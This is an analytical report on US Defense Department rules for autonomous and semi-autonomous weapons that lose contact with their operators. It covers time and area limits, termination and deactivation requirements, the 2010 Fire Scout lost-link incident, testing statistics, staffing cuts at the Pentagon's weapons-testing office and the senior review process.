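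Spoofing is harder to deal with than jamming. A jammed receiver has no signal, so the software can register that its position is uncertain, but a spoofed receiver may report a precise position that is wrong by many kilometres, far more than a margin of 1.5 km would cover. Designers can reduce this risk by comparing the satellite position with an independent source, such as motion sensors or images of the ground. The ICRC argues that anyone using a satellite-guided munition has to understand how it reacts to spoofing to judge whether an attack would be lawful, and that the same applies to the sensors of autonomous weapons.

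The area limit should apply to the target as well as to the munition. A seeker that can detect a radar 5 km away might find one well outside the area while the munition is still inside it. The directive calls for weapons to complete engagements within the area, so attacking that radar would break the limit.

### What makes a limit good or bad

A small area is not necessarily safe, since 1 square km of a city may contain thousands of people while 100 square km of open sea may contain only warships. The ICRC warns that changes on the ground can invalidate the judgments a commander made when activating the weapon. These changes become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the situation becomes more fluid.

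Some targets stay lawful for much longer than others. A military radar will almost certainly still be a military radar in 40 minutes. By contrast, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it. The army might drop the soldiers off and return the vehicle to its owner well within a 40-minute limit. Even a few minutes without contact could be too long for a target like that.

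Civilians may also enter the area after launch. If a road through the area carries 60 vehicles an hour, about 40 will cross it in 40 minutes, but only 10 in 10 minutes. Redrawing the area to leave out the road would avoid nearly all of them. Timing can matter as much as duration. An area that is empty at dawn may contain a busy market by eight o'clock, so a commander can set much better limits by knowing the local routine as well as the map.

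The age of the target information matters most when the targets move. In the example from Tan, a drone swarm arrives to find that a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier has scattered. If the tanks can drive at 30 km/h, they could by then be anywhere within 10 km of where the aircraft saw them, an area of about 314 square km, which is three times the size of the box. If the operator launches the munition at that point with a 40-minute limit, the sighting will be an hour old by the end of the flight, and the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square km.

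No area limit works well for an attack on moving tanks. An area large enough to contain them would probably contain villages too, while one small enough for somebody to check would probably miss the tanks. The ICRC reads the law of war as requiring up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A weapon that has lost contact cannot receive new information from its operator, so the main remedy is a shorter time limit. A radar at a fixed site is a much easier target because its location stays accurate, though information about nearby civilians may become outdated.

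Tight limits can make a weapon less effective. A radar crew that knows a munition has a 40-minute limit can switch the radar off for an hour and wait it out. The commander could respond by raising the limit to two hours, or by launching three munitions one after another, each with a 40-minute limit. The directive allows either approach. The second costs more, but it relies much less on old information because somebody can check the area again before each launch.

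### The Red Cross's proposed limits

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new legally binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Its proposals would limit how long such a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and the scale of its use, including the number of engagements. The weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off as far as feasible. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people.

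These proposals cover a different set of weapons from the directive. They exclude weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen, whereas the directive's limits also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The directive leaves out mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The ICRC gives no figures for time or area either, so its proposals alone would not settle whether 40 minutes or 100 square km is too much. Binding rules can contain numbers, as some older treaties do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions. A 1907 treaty on sea mines, which the ICRC also cites, required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them. But those treaties dealt with fairly narrow classes of weapon, and finding one number for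 every weapon that can select its own targets would be harder.

The largest practical difference between the directive and the ICRC's proposals is the condition about civilians. Under the directive, a commander could send the radar-hunting munition into an area that contained a few farms, as long as the attack complied with the law of war. Under the ICRC's proposals, the commander could use the munition only in an area with no civilians or civilian objects. That would often be possible at sea and in some deserts, but it would rule out much of the land where armies fight.

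The ICRC argues that its restrictions are based on existing practice, because militaries mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent and nearly always with a human supervisor. This describes ships' defensive guns reasonably well. The argument is weaker for weapons meant to fight under jamming, since militaries want them for situations in which nobody can supervise them. The ICRC regards the spread of loitering munitions and other offensive weapons as a reason to agree on limits soon. A military that expects to be jammed may instead be reluctant to give up such weapons before its rivals do. The ICRC acknowledges that the same reluctance has hampered the elimination of anti-personnel mines.

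## Ending the engagement or asking the operator

The 2023 text requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or get operator input. This termination requirement does not mention communications, but it is the closest the text comes to a rule on lost contact.

### When a weapon has to stop

The weapon's software has to check whether the weapon can still complete the engagement within its limits. If so, the weapon may continue; otherwise, its options depend on whether it has a working link to the operator.

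| | In contact | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Can finish within its limits | May continue | May continue |
| Cannot finish within its limits | Must stop, or get operator input before continuing | Must stop |

A weapon that loses contact with its operator may continue an engagement within its limits, just as it could with a link. If it can't finish within those limits, it must either end the engagement or get further input from its operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement.

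The 2023 text allows for limits other than time and area, so a commander could make the rule stricter by requiring a working link. The weapon would then have to stop as soon as its link failed. Some weapons, such as a drone that needs its pilot's approval for every shot, would have to stop anyway because they can't complete an engagement without a link, however much time they have left.

The 2012 version of the directive required weapons to "seek" additional operator input, and the 2023 version changed the verb to "obtain". Read literally, the 2012 wording let a weapon request input over a jammed link, receive no reply and continue the engagement. The new verb rules out that reading, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend.

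Neither version explains what counts as input. Input presumably includes an instruction to continue, a new time limit or a different target. But the limits have to match the commander's intentions as well as the operator's, so an operator probably can't approve an attack outside an area that the commander set. A degraded link can also delay the answer. It might arrive four minutes after the weapon requested it, when the truck being tracked may already be parked beside a clinic. The directive sets no expiry time for an answer, so designers would be wise to add one.

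Before starting an attack, the software also has to check that there is enough time to finish it. Suppose a loitering munition has a 40-minute limit and needs 30 seconds to dive onto its target. After 39 minutes and 30 seconds, it can no longer finish a new attack in time. If the software only compared the clock with the limit, it could start a dive at 39 minutes and 50 seconds and hit the target 20 seconds too late.

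### One munition in three situations

The cases below use the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example, with its 40-minute limit and 10 by 10 km box. In each case, jamming cuts the munition's link at minute 12, but it can still determine its position, and it reaches the box at minute 18. Because the munition is an autonomous weapon, we assume that senior officials have already approved it.

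In the simplest case, the munition detects an enemy radar of the right type inside the box at minute 20. The remaining 20 minutes are enough time to attack, so the termination requirement permits it. The munition has been out of contact for eight minutes, but the commander and operator exercised their judgment before launch.

Now suppose no radar appears at minute 20. At minute 25 the commander learns that friendly troops have moved into the box and cancels the mission. The operator sends the order, but the munition does not receive it. At minute 30 the munition detects a radar and destroys it. The operator might watch this happen, because a jammer near the box could drown out signals to the munition without blocking the video it sends back.

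Whether that attack complies with the directive depends on whether the commander's intentions are judged at launch or at the moment of the strike. Judging them at launch makes more sense, because the directive expressly accepts "fire and forget" missiles, which often can't receive a cancellation either. The termination requirement would then permit the attack. If the intentions were judged at the strike, the munition would have had no authority to attack anything after minute 25, and no weapon that lost contact would be certain to comply unless it stopped immediately.

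The definition of an unintended engagement is harder to avoid because it depends on intent, and by minute 30 the commander did not want the munition to hit anything. On that reading, the munition caused an unintended engagement even though it worked as designed. The duty to reduce such engagements to acceptable levels would still apply, but it would not specify what the designers should change.

The time limit at least restricts how long a cancelled mission can continue. After minute 25 the munition has 15 minutes left, enough to fly 25 km and search up to a quarter of the box. A designer could shorten this time further by requiring the operator to renew permission at regular intervals. If permission lasted ten minutes from the last contact, the munition would disarm itself at minute 22. It could still attack the radar that appeared at minute 20, but not the one at minute 30.

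That protection would cut the munition's time to search the box from 22 minutes to four, so it could cover about 7 square km instead of 37. A commander who expects jamming might reasonably prefer a shorter overall limit, which works the same way whether or not the enemy interferes. The directive allows both approaches but does not require either.

In the last case, nobody cancels the mission. At minute 33 the munition detects a radar mounted on a truck 5 km away, just inside the edge of the box, and needs three minutes to reach it. At minute 35 the truck drives out of the box. The munition may still have a clear signal from the radar, but it can no longer complete the attack within its area. It must break off unless it has a link and can get the operator's approval to follow the truck.

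The munition still has five minutes left and could probably use them to search the box for another radar. If "engagement" means the attack on one target, the munition has ended that engagement and may begin another. If it means the whole search, the munition can still complete the search within its limits. If the operator had instead sent a semi-autonomous weapon against that particular radar, it would not be allowed to attack anything else.

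### What "terminate" can mean

The directive requires the weapon to "terminate" the engagement but does not define the term or specify a method. Ending the engagement does not necessarily mean ending the flight. A munition that disarmed its warhead and kept flying as a surveillance drone would comply.

For a pilotless aircraft, the mildest response is to circle and wait. The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) described this as the normal behaviour of unmanned aircraft when communications fail, and reported that operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. Waiting does little harm if the outage is short, but under jamming it may only use up fuel and give the enemy longer to shoot the aircraft down. The aircraft also needs another plan for when its fuel runs low.

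Returning to base saves the aircraft and keeps it out of enemy hands. It suits an expensive drone much better than a loitering munition, which may have no way to land safely. The munition in the example could be 40 km from its launcher when its time expires. Flying back would take another 24 minutes, so it would need 64 minutes of endurance to use the full 40-minute limit. It would also be carrying explosives towards its own side's troops, and an enemy could follow it to the launcher.

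An aircraft that loses contact may not return. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes a Predator drone that lost its link almost 19 hours into a planned 22-hour mission. The crew followed the standard procedures but could not restore contact. The aircraft never came back to base, and searchers found no wreckage. The Air Force presumed it had crashed, at a cost of about $4.4 million.

Landing or ditching immediately avoids the long flight home but requires choosing a safe place. In March 2012 a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, could not lock on to the landing system of its ship, the USS Simpson. According to *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*, a notice from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and terminated the flight. The crew then recovered it from the sea at night. Those operators still had control of the aircraft.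 Without a link, the software would have to choose the place, and on land the enemy might reach the aircraft first.

Self-destruction keeps the technology from the enemy and can avoid leaving a live warhead on the ground. But the military always loses the weapon, and debris may hit people below. Self-destruction can also start by accident. In June 2011 the Pentagon's testing office reported that a wire from an operator's headset had pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence, according to Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self destructs unmanned Navy copter*. The sequence needed several steps, and the aircraft survived. An automatic version would face a similar risk if a faulty sensor or a brief loss of signal could set it off.

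Disarming the warhead and letting the munition fall is simpler, but it leaves a damaged, possibly intact weapon for the enemy to study and explosives that a child might find. The directive does not apply to unexploded ordnance, so it gives little guidance on what happens afterwards.

It would be hard to write one rule for all these weapons. A cheap munition over open sea can safely destroy itself, while a large drone over a city should probably fly somewhere else first. But the directive could have required designers to choose a method and justify it. As written, a weapon meets the termination requirement once it ends its attack, even if it then comes down somewhere dangerous. Only the more general requirements on safety and the consequences of failure cover where it comes down.

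### Jamming a weapon to make it stop

An enemy can trigger any automatic response to lost contact by jamming the link. If munitions turn back whenever their links fail, one jammer might turn back a whole swarm. If they destroy themselves instead, the jammer is as effective as an anti-aircraft gun, without the risk of running out of ammunition.

The termination requirement avoids much of this problem because lost contact does not trigger it. A munition whose link is jammed can keep searching its assigned area until its time runs out. This is probably the best military argument for tying the requirement to the weapon's time and area limits rather than to its communications link.

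An enemy can still trigger the requirement by jamming satellite navigation until the munition can't confirm that it is inside its box. Without a link to its operator, the munition would then have to end the engagement. The enemy could also drive a mobile radar out of the box, if it could guess where the edge was. Better navigation reduces the vulnerability to jamming without loosening the rule. A larger box would help against both tactics, but would put the people who live in the added area at risk.

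Rivals may accept fewer restrictions. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. Tan writes that it can operate where radio control is impossible, and can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Public reports do not establish what limits Russia sets on its time or area of operation. The V2U shows why militaries are reluctant to allow attacks only when the link is working, but it is not evidence that they need to give up other limits, such as those on time and area.

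### Deactivating a weapon that nobody can reach

Two other parts of the directive concern switching weapons off. One is the "governable" principle from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 text applies it to AI capabilities in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 text predates the principles and has no equivalent.

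The Defense Innovation Board, an independent group that advises the Secretary of Defense, drafted the principles. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reported that a representative of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, made a much more specific request to the board, that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their human operators.

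The Defense Innovation Board changed the wording but did not adopt that rule. The original draft called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Some members argued that this left too much to chance, so the final text, which the board issued on 31 October 2019, called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles on 21 February 2020, and the version in the directive omits "human or automated". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said there "has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. This leaves open whether a person must be able to do it.

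The omission matters for weapons out of contact. If a person must be able to deactivate the weapon, munitions beyond radio contact and most missiles without a data link can't satisfy the principle. Since the directive clearly allows such weapons, automatic deactivation presumably satisfies the principle. The board's wording would have made this explicit.

Automatic deactivation works well only for some faults. A separate timer can detect that the munition has been flying for 41 minutes, and a separate navigation unit may detect that it has left its assigned area. Neither can detect that the munition has mistaken a civilian weather radar for a military one. The software that made the mistake will usually have assigned the identification high confidence, so it won't trigger a shutdown. An operator watching the video might have noticed the mistake, so automatic deactivation is a poor substitute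 for a communications link when the main danger is misidentification.

The principle also refers to unintended behaviour, and losing contact isn't a behaviour of the weapon. In the cancelled mission, the munition that attacked at minute 30 did what its designers intended, so the principle arguably did not require it to deactivate. The principle would have applied more clearly if the munition had left the box and kept attacking.

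The other relevant rule, which appears in both versions of the directive, requires the interface between people and the weapon to provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The rule does not guarantee that these procedures will work regardless of distance or jamming, so an operator could follow them correctly and still have no effect on a munition 35 km away.

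One way to make the rule meaningful is to treat deactivation as something the operator sets up before launch. The operator would choose when the munition disarms, what it does next and whether losing contact makes it disarm sooner. The 2023 text also requires an interface that shows which actions the system will perform and gives transparent feedback on its status. A munition that has lost contact can't send feedback, but the operator's screen could still show the time of its last message, the area it might have reached and the time it should disarm. This would help the operator warn friendly troops, though not stop the attack.

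The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the pending update of the directive, may make the question harder to avoid. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either while a weapon is out of contact, so a strict reading would rule out many of the weapons the Pentagon wants for jammed environments. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. That clause seems aimed mainly at suppliers, but if a weapon stopped whenever its link failed, an enemy could prevent its use by jamming the link. The update has to be consistent with both policies.

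### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout during a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), operators lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff. The Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if this happened, but it flew northwest, away from the base.

The Navy's unmanned helicopter travelled about 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quoted a Navy spokesman who said it was about 40 miles from the city and that controllers had no communication with it for about 20 minutes. The Navy notified the Federal Aviation Administration, which monitored the flight. The helicopter's transponder also broadcast a code showing it had lost communications. The operators eventually switched to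 another ground control station, restored the link and landed the aircraft at Webster Field.

A Navy commander told the New York Times that the automatic return "did not happen as planned," according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures, and an admiral called it a "software logic flaw". The Register, drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, said a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing it to abandon the routine and fly off course.

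The Navy grounded the Fire Scouts, restricted how they could operate and developed a software fix. Flights were due to resume on 20 September, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010), and the Navy moved them to Yuma, Arizona. By then the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours, and the Navy's spokesman knew of no similar incident.

The directive did not exist in 2010, and it would have excluded the Fire Scout, which was then an unarmed surveillance aircraft. In November 2011 the Navy awarded the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, a $17 million contract to arm the helicopter with a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy grounds Fire Scout helicopter drones after 2 crashes*. The directive would cover an armed Fire Scout, and a flaw in the helicopter's lost-link routine could matter far more.

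If The Register's account is right, the routine failed because a message arrived at the wrong moment. That could easily happen to a weapon that is being jammed, since a link often drops out and comes back several times before it fails completely. The munition in the example might receive half a command at minute 12, or an old command that its radio had delayed. Its software has to handle these cases as well as complete silence.

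The Fire Scout's operators recovered it by restoring contact, which may be impossible when an enemy jams every frequency they can use. The Register also described an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety protocols after operators lost control of it. They never regained control, and an American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. Few units will have a fighter available to chase a loitering munition. Instead, a designer can give the munition a separate timer, wired to disarm the warhead at minute 40 regardless of what the flight software is doing.

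## Testing how the weapon behaves without a link

A backup timer or lost-link routine can contain a fault that nobody notices until it has to run. The directive relies on testing to find such faults before a weapon enters service.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires "rigorous" verification and validation of the hardware and software in every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Verification checks whether the weapon meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. If the specification requires the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples to disarm 40 minutes after launch, verification would check that it does. Validation might reveal that operators switch the munition on ten minutes before launch and assume the clock starts then, so it stays armed ten minutes longer than they think.

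The weapon also has to pass "realistic" developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and fix them. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. The tests have to show that it works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For a weapon with a data link, that clearly includes jamming and spoofing. An adaptive enemy changes tactics after seeing what works, so a jammer that transmits steadily on one frequency would be a poor test. A good tester would cut the link on the way to the search area, during the search and in the final dive. They would also restore it for a second or two, replay an old command, and jam satellite navigation at the same time.

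Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which can arise when parts that each work correctly interact badly. Suppose one routine makes the munition climb when its signal weakens, and another makes it descend to inspect a possible target. Near a jammer, it might alternate between climbing and descending until its time ran out. Neither routine has a bug, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

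These testing rules apply to every programme, including those on a fast-track acquisition route and those the Pentagon's central testing officials don't oversee.

### Losing the link as a change of state

The glossary defines an "operating state" as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A vector here is a list of values, such as whether the link works, how much time remains and whether the warhead is armed. Losing the link changes one of those values and so puts the weapon into a different operating state.

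A "state transition matrix" shows which states the weapon can move between. A very simple one for the munition might look like this, where "yes" means that the software allows the change.

| From | To searching, link up | To searching, link down | To attacking | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, link up | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching, link down | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
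| Disarmed | No | No | No | – |

When a jammer cuts the link during the search, the second row applies instead of the first. The munition may still attack, though a more cautious commander might want "no" in that cell.

The matrix matters most when programmers update the software. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers have to check whether each update has created new operating states. A new or revised state needs extra testing, and a change to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E", which means testing the complete weapon again. For example, an update that lets a disarmed munition rearm when its link returns might change only a few lines of code, but it changes a "no" in the bottom row to a "yes". An enemy who can imitate the operator's signal might then be able to rearm the munition, and testing only the new lines would miss that risk.

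Real weapons have far more states than this. Suppose a munition's link can be working, degraded or lost, and its position estimate can be reliable, uncertain or unknown. It can be inside or outside its box, with or without enough time to attack, and it can be travelling, searching, attacking or disarmed. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 144 combinations and 20,592 possible moves between them. Many of these moves can't occur, but testers still couldn't test all the rest in flight. The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington seems to have failed during a move of this kind.

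The directive does not specify how finely a programme should divide its states. If a team recorded only "flying" and "attacking", neither losing the link nor updating what the weapon does next would appear as a change. Designers would be wise to list the state of the link explicitly.

The retesting rules are also in some tension with the requirement that testers confirm a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Reprogramming would help if an enemy introduced a new decoy, but each new version may need more testing, and an enemy could change its decoys faster than testers can fly trials. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible", and testers probably can't keep up without them.

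### How much confidence is sufficient

The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and kept to their limits. The 2023 text changed this to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls "a softer requirement".

The new requirement is softer, but no amount of testing could have met the old one. Suppose a munition has to end an engagement without a link in 300 trials and succeeds every time. A munition that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so testers could claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 launches in which the munition had to stop could include about ten failures.

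The true rate might be much lower, but 300 trials can't show it. With no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 2,000 hours of flying at 40 minutes each. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A backup can reduce the number of trials needed. If the flight software and a separate timer each fail less than 1% of the time, and they fail independently, both should fail together less than once in 10,000 attempts to stop. Testers could support that figure with about 300 trials of each, instead of about 30,000 trials of the whole munition. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both, such as a faulty clock that they share.

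The 300 trials may also be less informative than they look. If testers divide them equally among ten kinds of jamming, they have only 30 trials of each, and the failure rate under any one kind could be as high as 9.5%. If they use the same jammer every time, most of what they learn will apply only to that jammer.

The directive gives no figure for "sufficient". It requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects these thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be. For weapons that need senior review, the testing standard must also reflect the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition for use near a town should therefore need stronger evidence than one for the open sea.

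The 2023 text still uses the word "ensure" in its section on testing, to state the purpose of the tests. That makes sense as an aim, but "sufficient confidence" describes more accurately what testers can deliver. It would be a better standard if it included a number.

### What level of failure is acceptable

The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, so testers have to count how often a munition gives up an attack it should have completed, as well as how often it fails to stop. A munition that never attacked anything would pass all 300 trials of its ability to stop.

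Suppose the designers make the munition disarm at the first sign of navigation trouble. This might halve the number of times it fails to stop, but also make it abandon 30% of its legitimate attacks. The Pentagon could reject that design, because the weapon also has to meet its mission objectives.

A munition that fails to stop causes an unintended engagement only if it also finds something to hit. If one in ten failures caused an unintended engagement, the ten failures in 1,000 launches would cause about one. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the munition is flying. At sea it might destroy a navigation radar on an empty barge, while near an airport it might kill air traffic controllers.

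There is a reasonable case for accepting some risk, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing and a rule against any risk would ban artillery too. But armies have fired artillery for centuries and know roughly how often shells miss. They have much less experience with software that picks targets under jamming, so any estimate of its error rate depends heavily on the tests.

### Test ranges and real jamming

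The calculations above assume that trials resemble actual use. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledges that they often don't. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". Of 26 evaluations of all kinds of systems, the office judged testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The problems included safety restrictions and unrealistic conditions on test ranges. Testers also examined cyber threats more often than electromagnetic threats such as jamming.

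One chapter of that report, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recommends buying more jammers, of more kinds, to imitate the ones enemies use against GPS and data links. It also calls for simulated ranges where developers can test the hardware and software of autonomous systems. Developers can run thousands of trials in simulation, but only physical tests can show whether the simulated jamming is realistic. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office rejected one test plan and one overall testing strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their models properly.

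Jamming is hard to practise in the United States because it can disrupt civilian aircraft and other GPS users. This has made intense electronic warfare trials nearly impossible at most American ranges, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Tactics Are Rewriting US Military Strategy in Real Time*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In the article, Chris Bonzagni, a former programme manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, says most American test environments "just don't come close" to what drones face in Ukraine.

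The same unit ran a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025, where five companies tested drones and radios against simulated jamming. Most of the companies were flying outside a laboratory for the first time, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025). They struggled at first to follow routes and track targets, partly because of the jamming, but several improved during the trial.

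Two of the companies brought attack drones, and neither did well under electronic warfare. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reported that one, made by AV, repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. The other, made by Dragoon, flew past its target in a separate run, hit the ground and caught fire.

These were early trials of products the Pentagon was still considering, so they are weak evidence about weapons in service. They also mainly tested whether the drones could complete a mission, not whether they would stop when they should. A drone that overshoots its target over a town might hit a house, so testers should record where failed weapons come down as well as how many reach their targets.

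### Who does the testing

The military services do most of the testing of their own weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. DOT&E oversees operational testing standards. For major programmes and others on its oversight list, it also approves operational test plans and judges whether the weapons meet the standards. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

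DOT&E has lost much of its staff. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also allowed 15 military personnel, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

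The office had recovered only slightly by January 2026, when it had 45 authorised civilian positions, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, so the office is short of people who can judge whether a jamming test is realistic. The reorganisation also closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

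Four months before the staff cuts, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's testers already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare.

GAO found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times noted that the agency did not identify a confirmed case. The staff who warned of the risk also had an interest in reversing the cuts. Hegseth argues more broadly that slow testing leaves troops to fight without new weapons while they wait. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That may be a good trade for a truck, but it is a worse one for a weapon out of contact, because a fault that testers miss may appear when nobody can intervene.

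GAO found that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid certain operational tests.

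The directive's testing rules still apply to weapons that are not on the list, but the services then check their own work with less outside scrutiny. This could particularly weaken the rules on retesting, because the extra tests for new operating states, and the possible retest of the whole weapon, happen "as directed by the DOT&E". The services must also test changes themselves, but DOT&E is a small office and may not notice that an update has altered what a munition does when its link fails, so it may never direct the extra tests.

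Congress has tried to restore some of this capacity. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent to Hegseth in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They argued that the Pentagon was not doing so. DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload in June 2026.

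Outsiders may also find it harder to learn how weapons perform in tests. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a Washington watchdog group, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon said it did so to strengthen operational security. The files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has published links to them.

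## The senior review and what is exempt from it

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 directive, it described this review as "something more" than the testing and oversight that every weapon gets. A weapon designed to choose and attack targets after losing contact with its operators needs the review unless it fits one of a few exemptions.

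### Who submits a weapon and who approves it

The organisation responsible for the weapon, usually a military department such as the Navy but sometimes Special Operations Command or a defence agency, submits the request for review. Under the 2023 text, the request goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz then ran. Scharre (2023) points out in *Noteworthy*, the annotated copy of the new text, that the previous version left programme staff unsure whom to approach.

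The approving officials also changed.

| Stage | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

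The under secretaries changed because the Pentagon split the old acquisition and technology post in two in 2018. The research official now takes part in the first review and the acquisition official in the second.

It is less clear why the Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman, the country's highest-ranking officer. Scharre's notes list the Vice Chairman as an approver under the 2012 text too, but that text names the Chairman. The Pentagon may just have wanted to reduce the Chairman's workload.

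All three officials have to approve the weapon, so any one of them can block it. The directive sets no deadline for their decision.

For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a standard decision point in Pentagon acquisition. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology-maturation phase. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, no matter how the Pentagon acquired it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count, but a commander who took ten prototype munitions to a war would be fielding them.

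A weapon that the Pentagon will develop and field needs both reviews. This suggests that a weapon bought ready-made from a company or an ally may need only the second.

### The working group

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the three officials during a review. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair. Its members, who can't be contractors, come from the offices of the other two under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief AI officer and the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office. The Joint Staff also sends representatives, including one from its communications directorate, who is probably familiar with jamming.

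If a programme asks, the group advises it on whether its weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers might raise. The group cannot approve or reject a weapon. Horowitz called the group "essentially a clearing house", according to DefenseScoop.

A team that wrongly believes its drone is exempt might never ask for a review. The 2023 text partly addresses this by directing that acquisition guidance require programmes to document any exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick. But the directive doesn't specify who decides that a weapon is exempt, or require the working group to check that decision.

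### When a modified weapon must return

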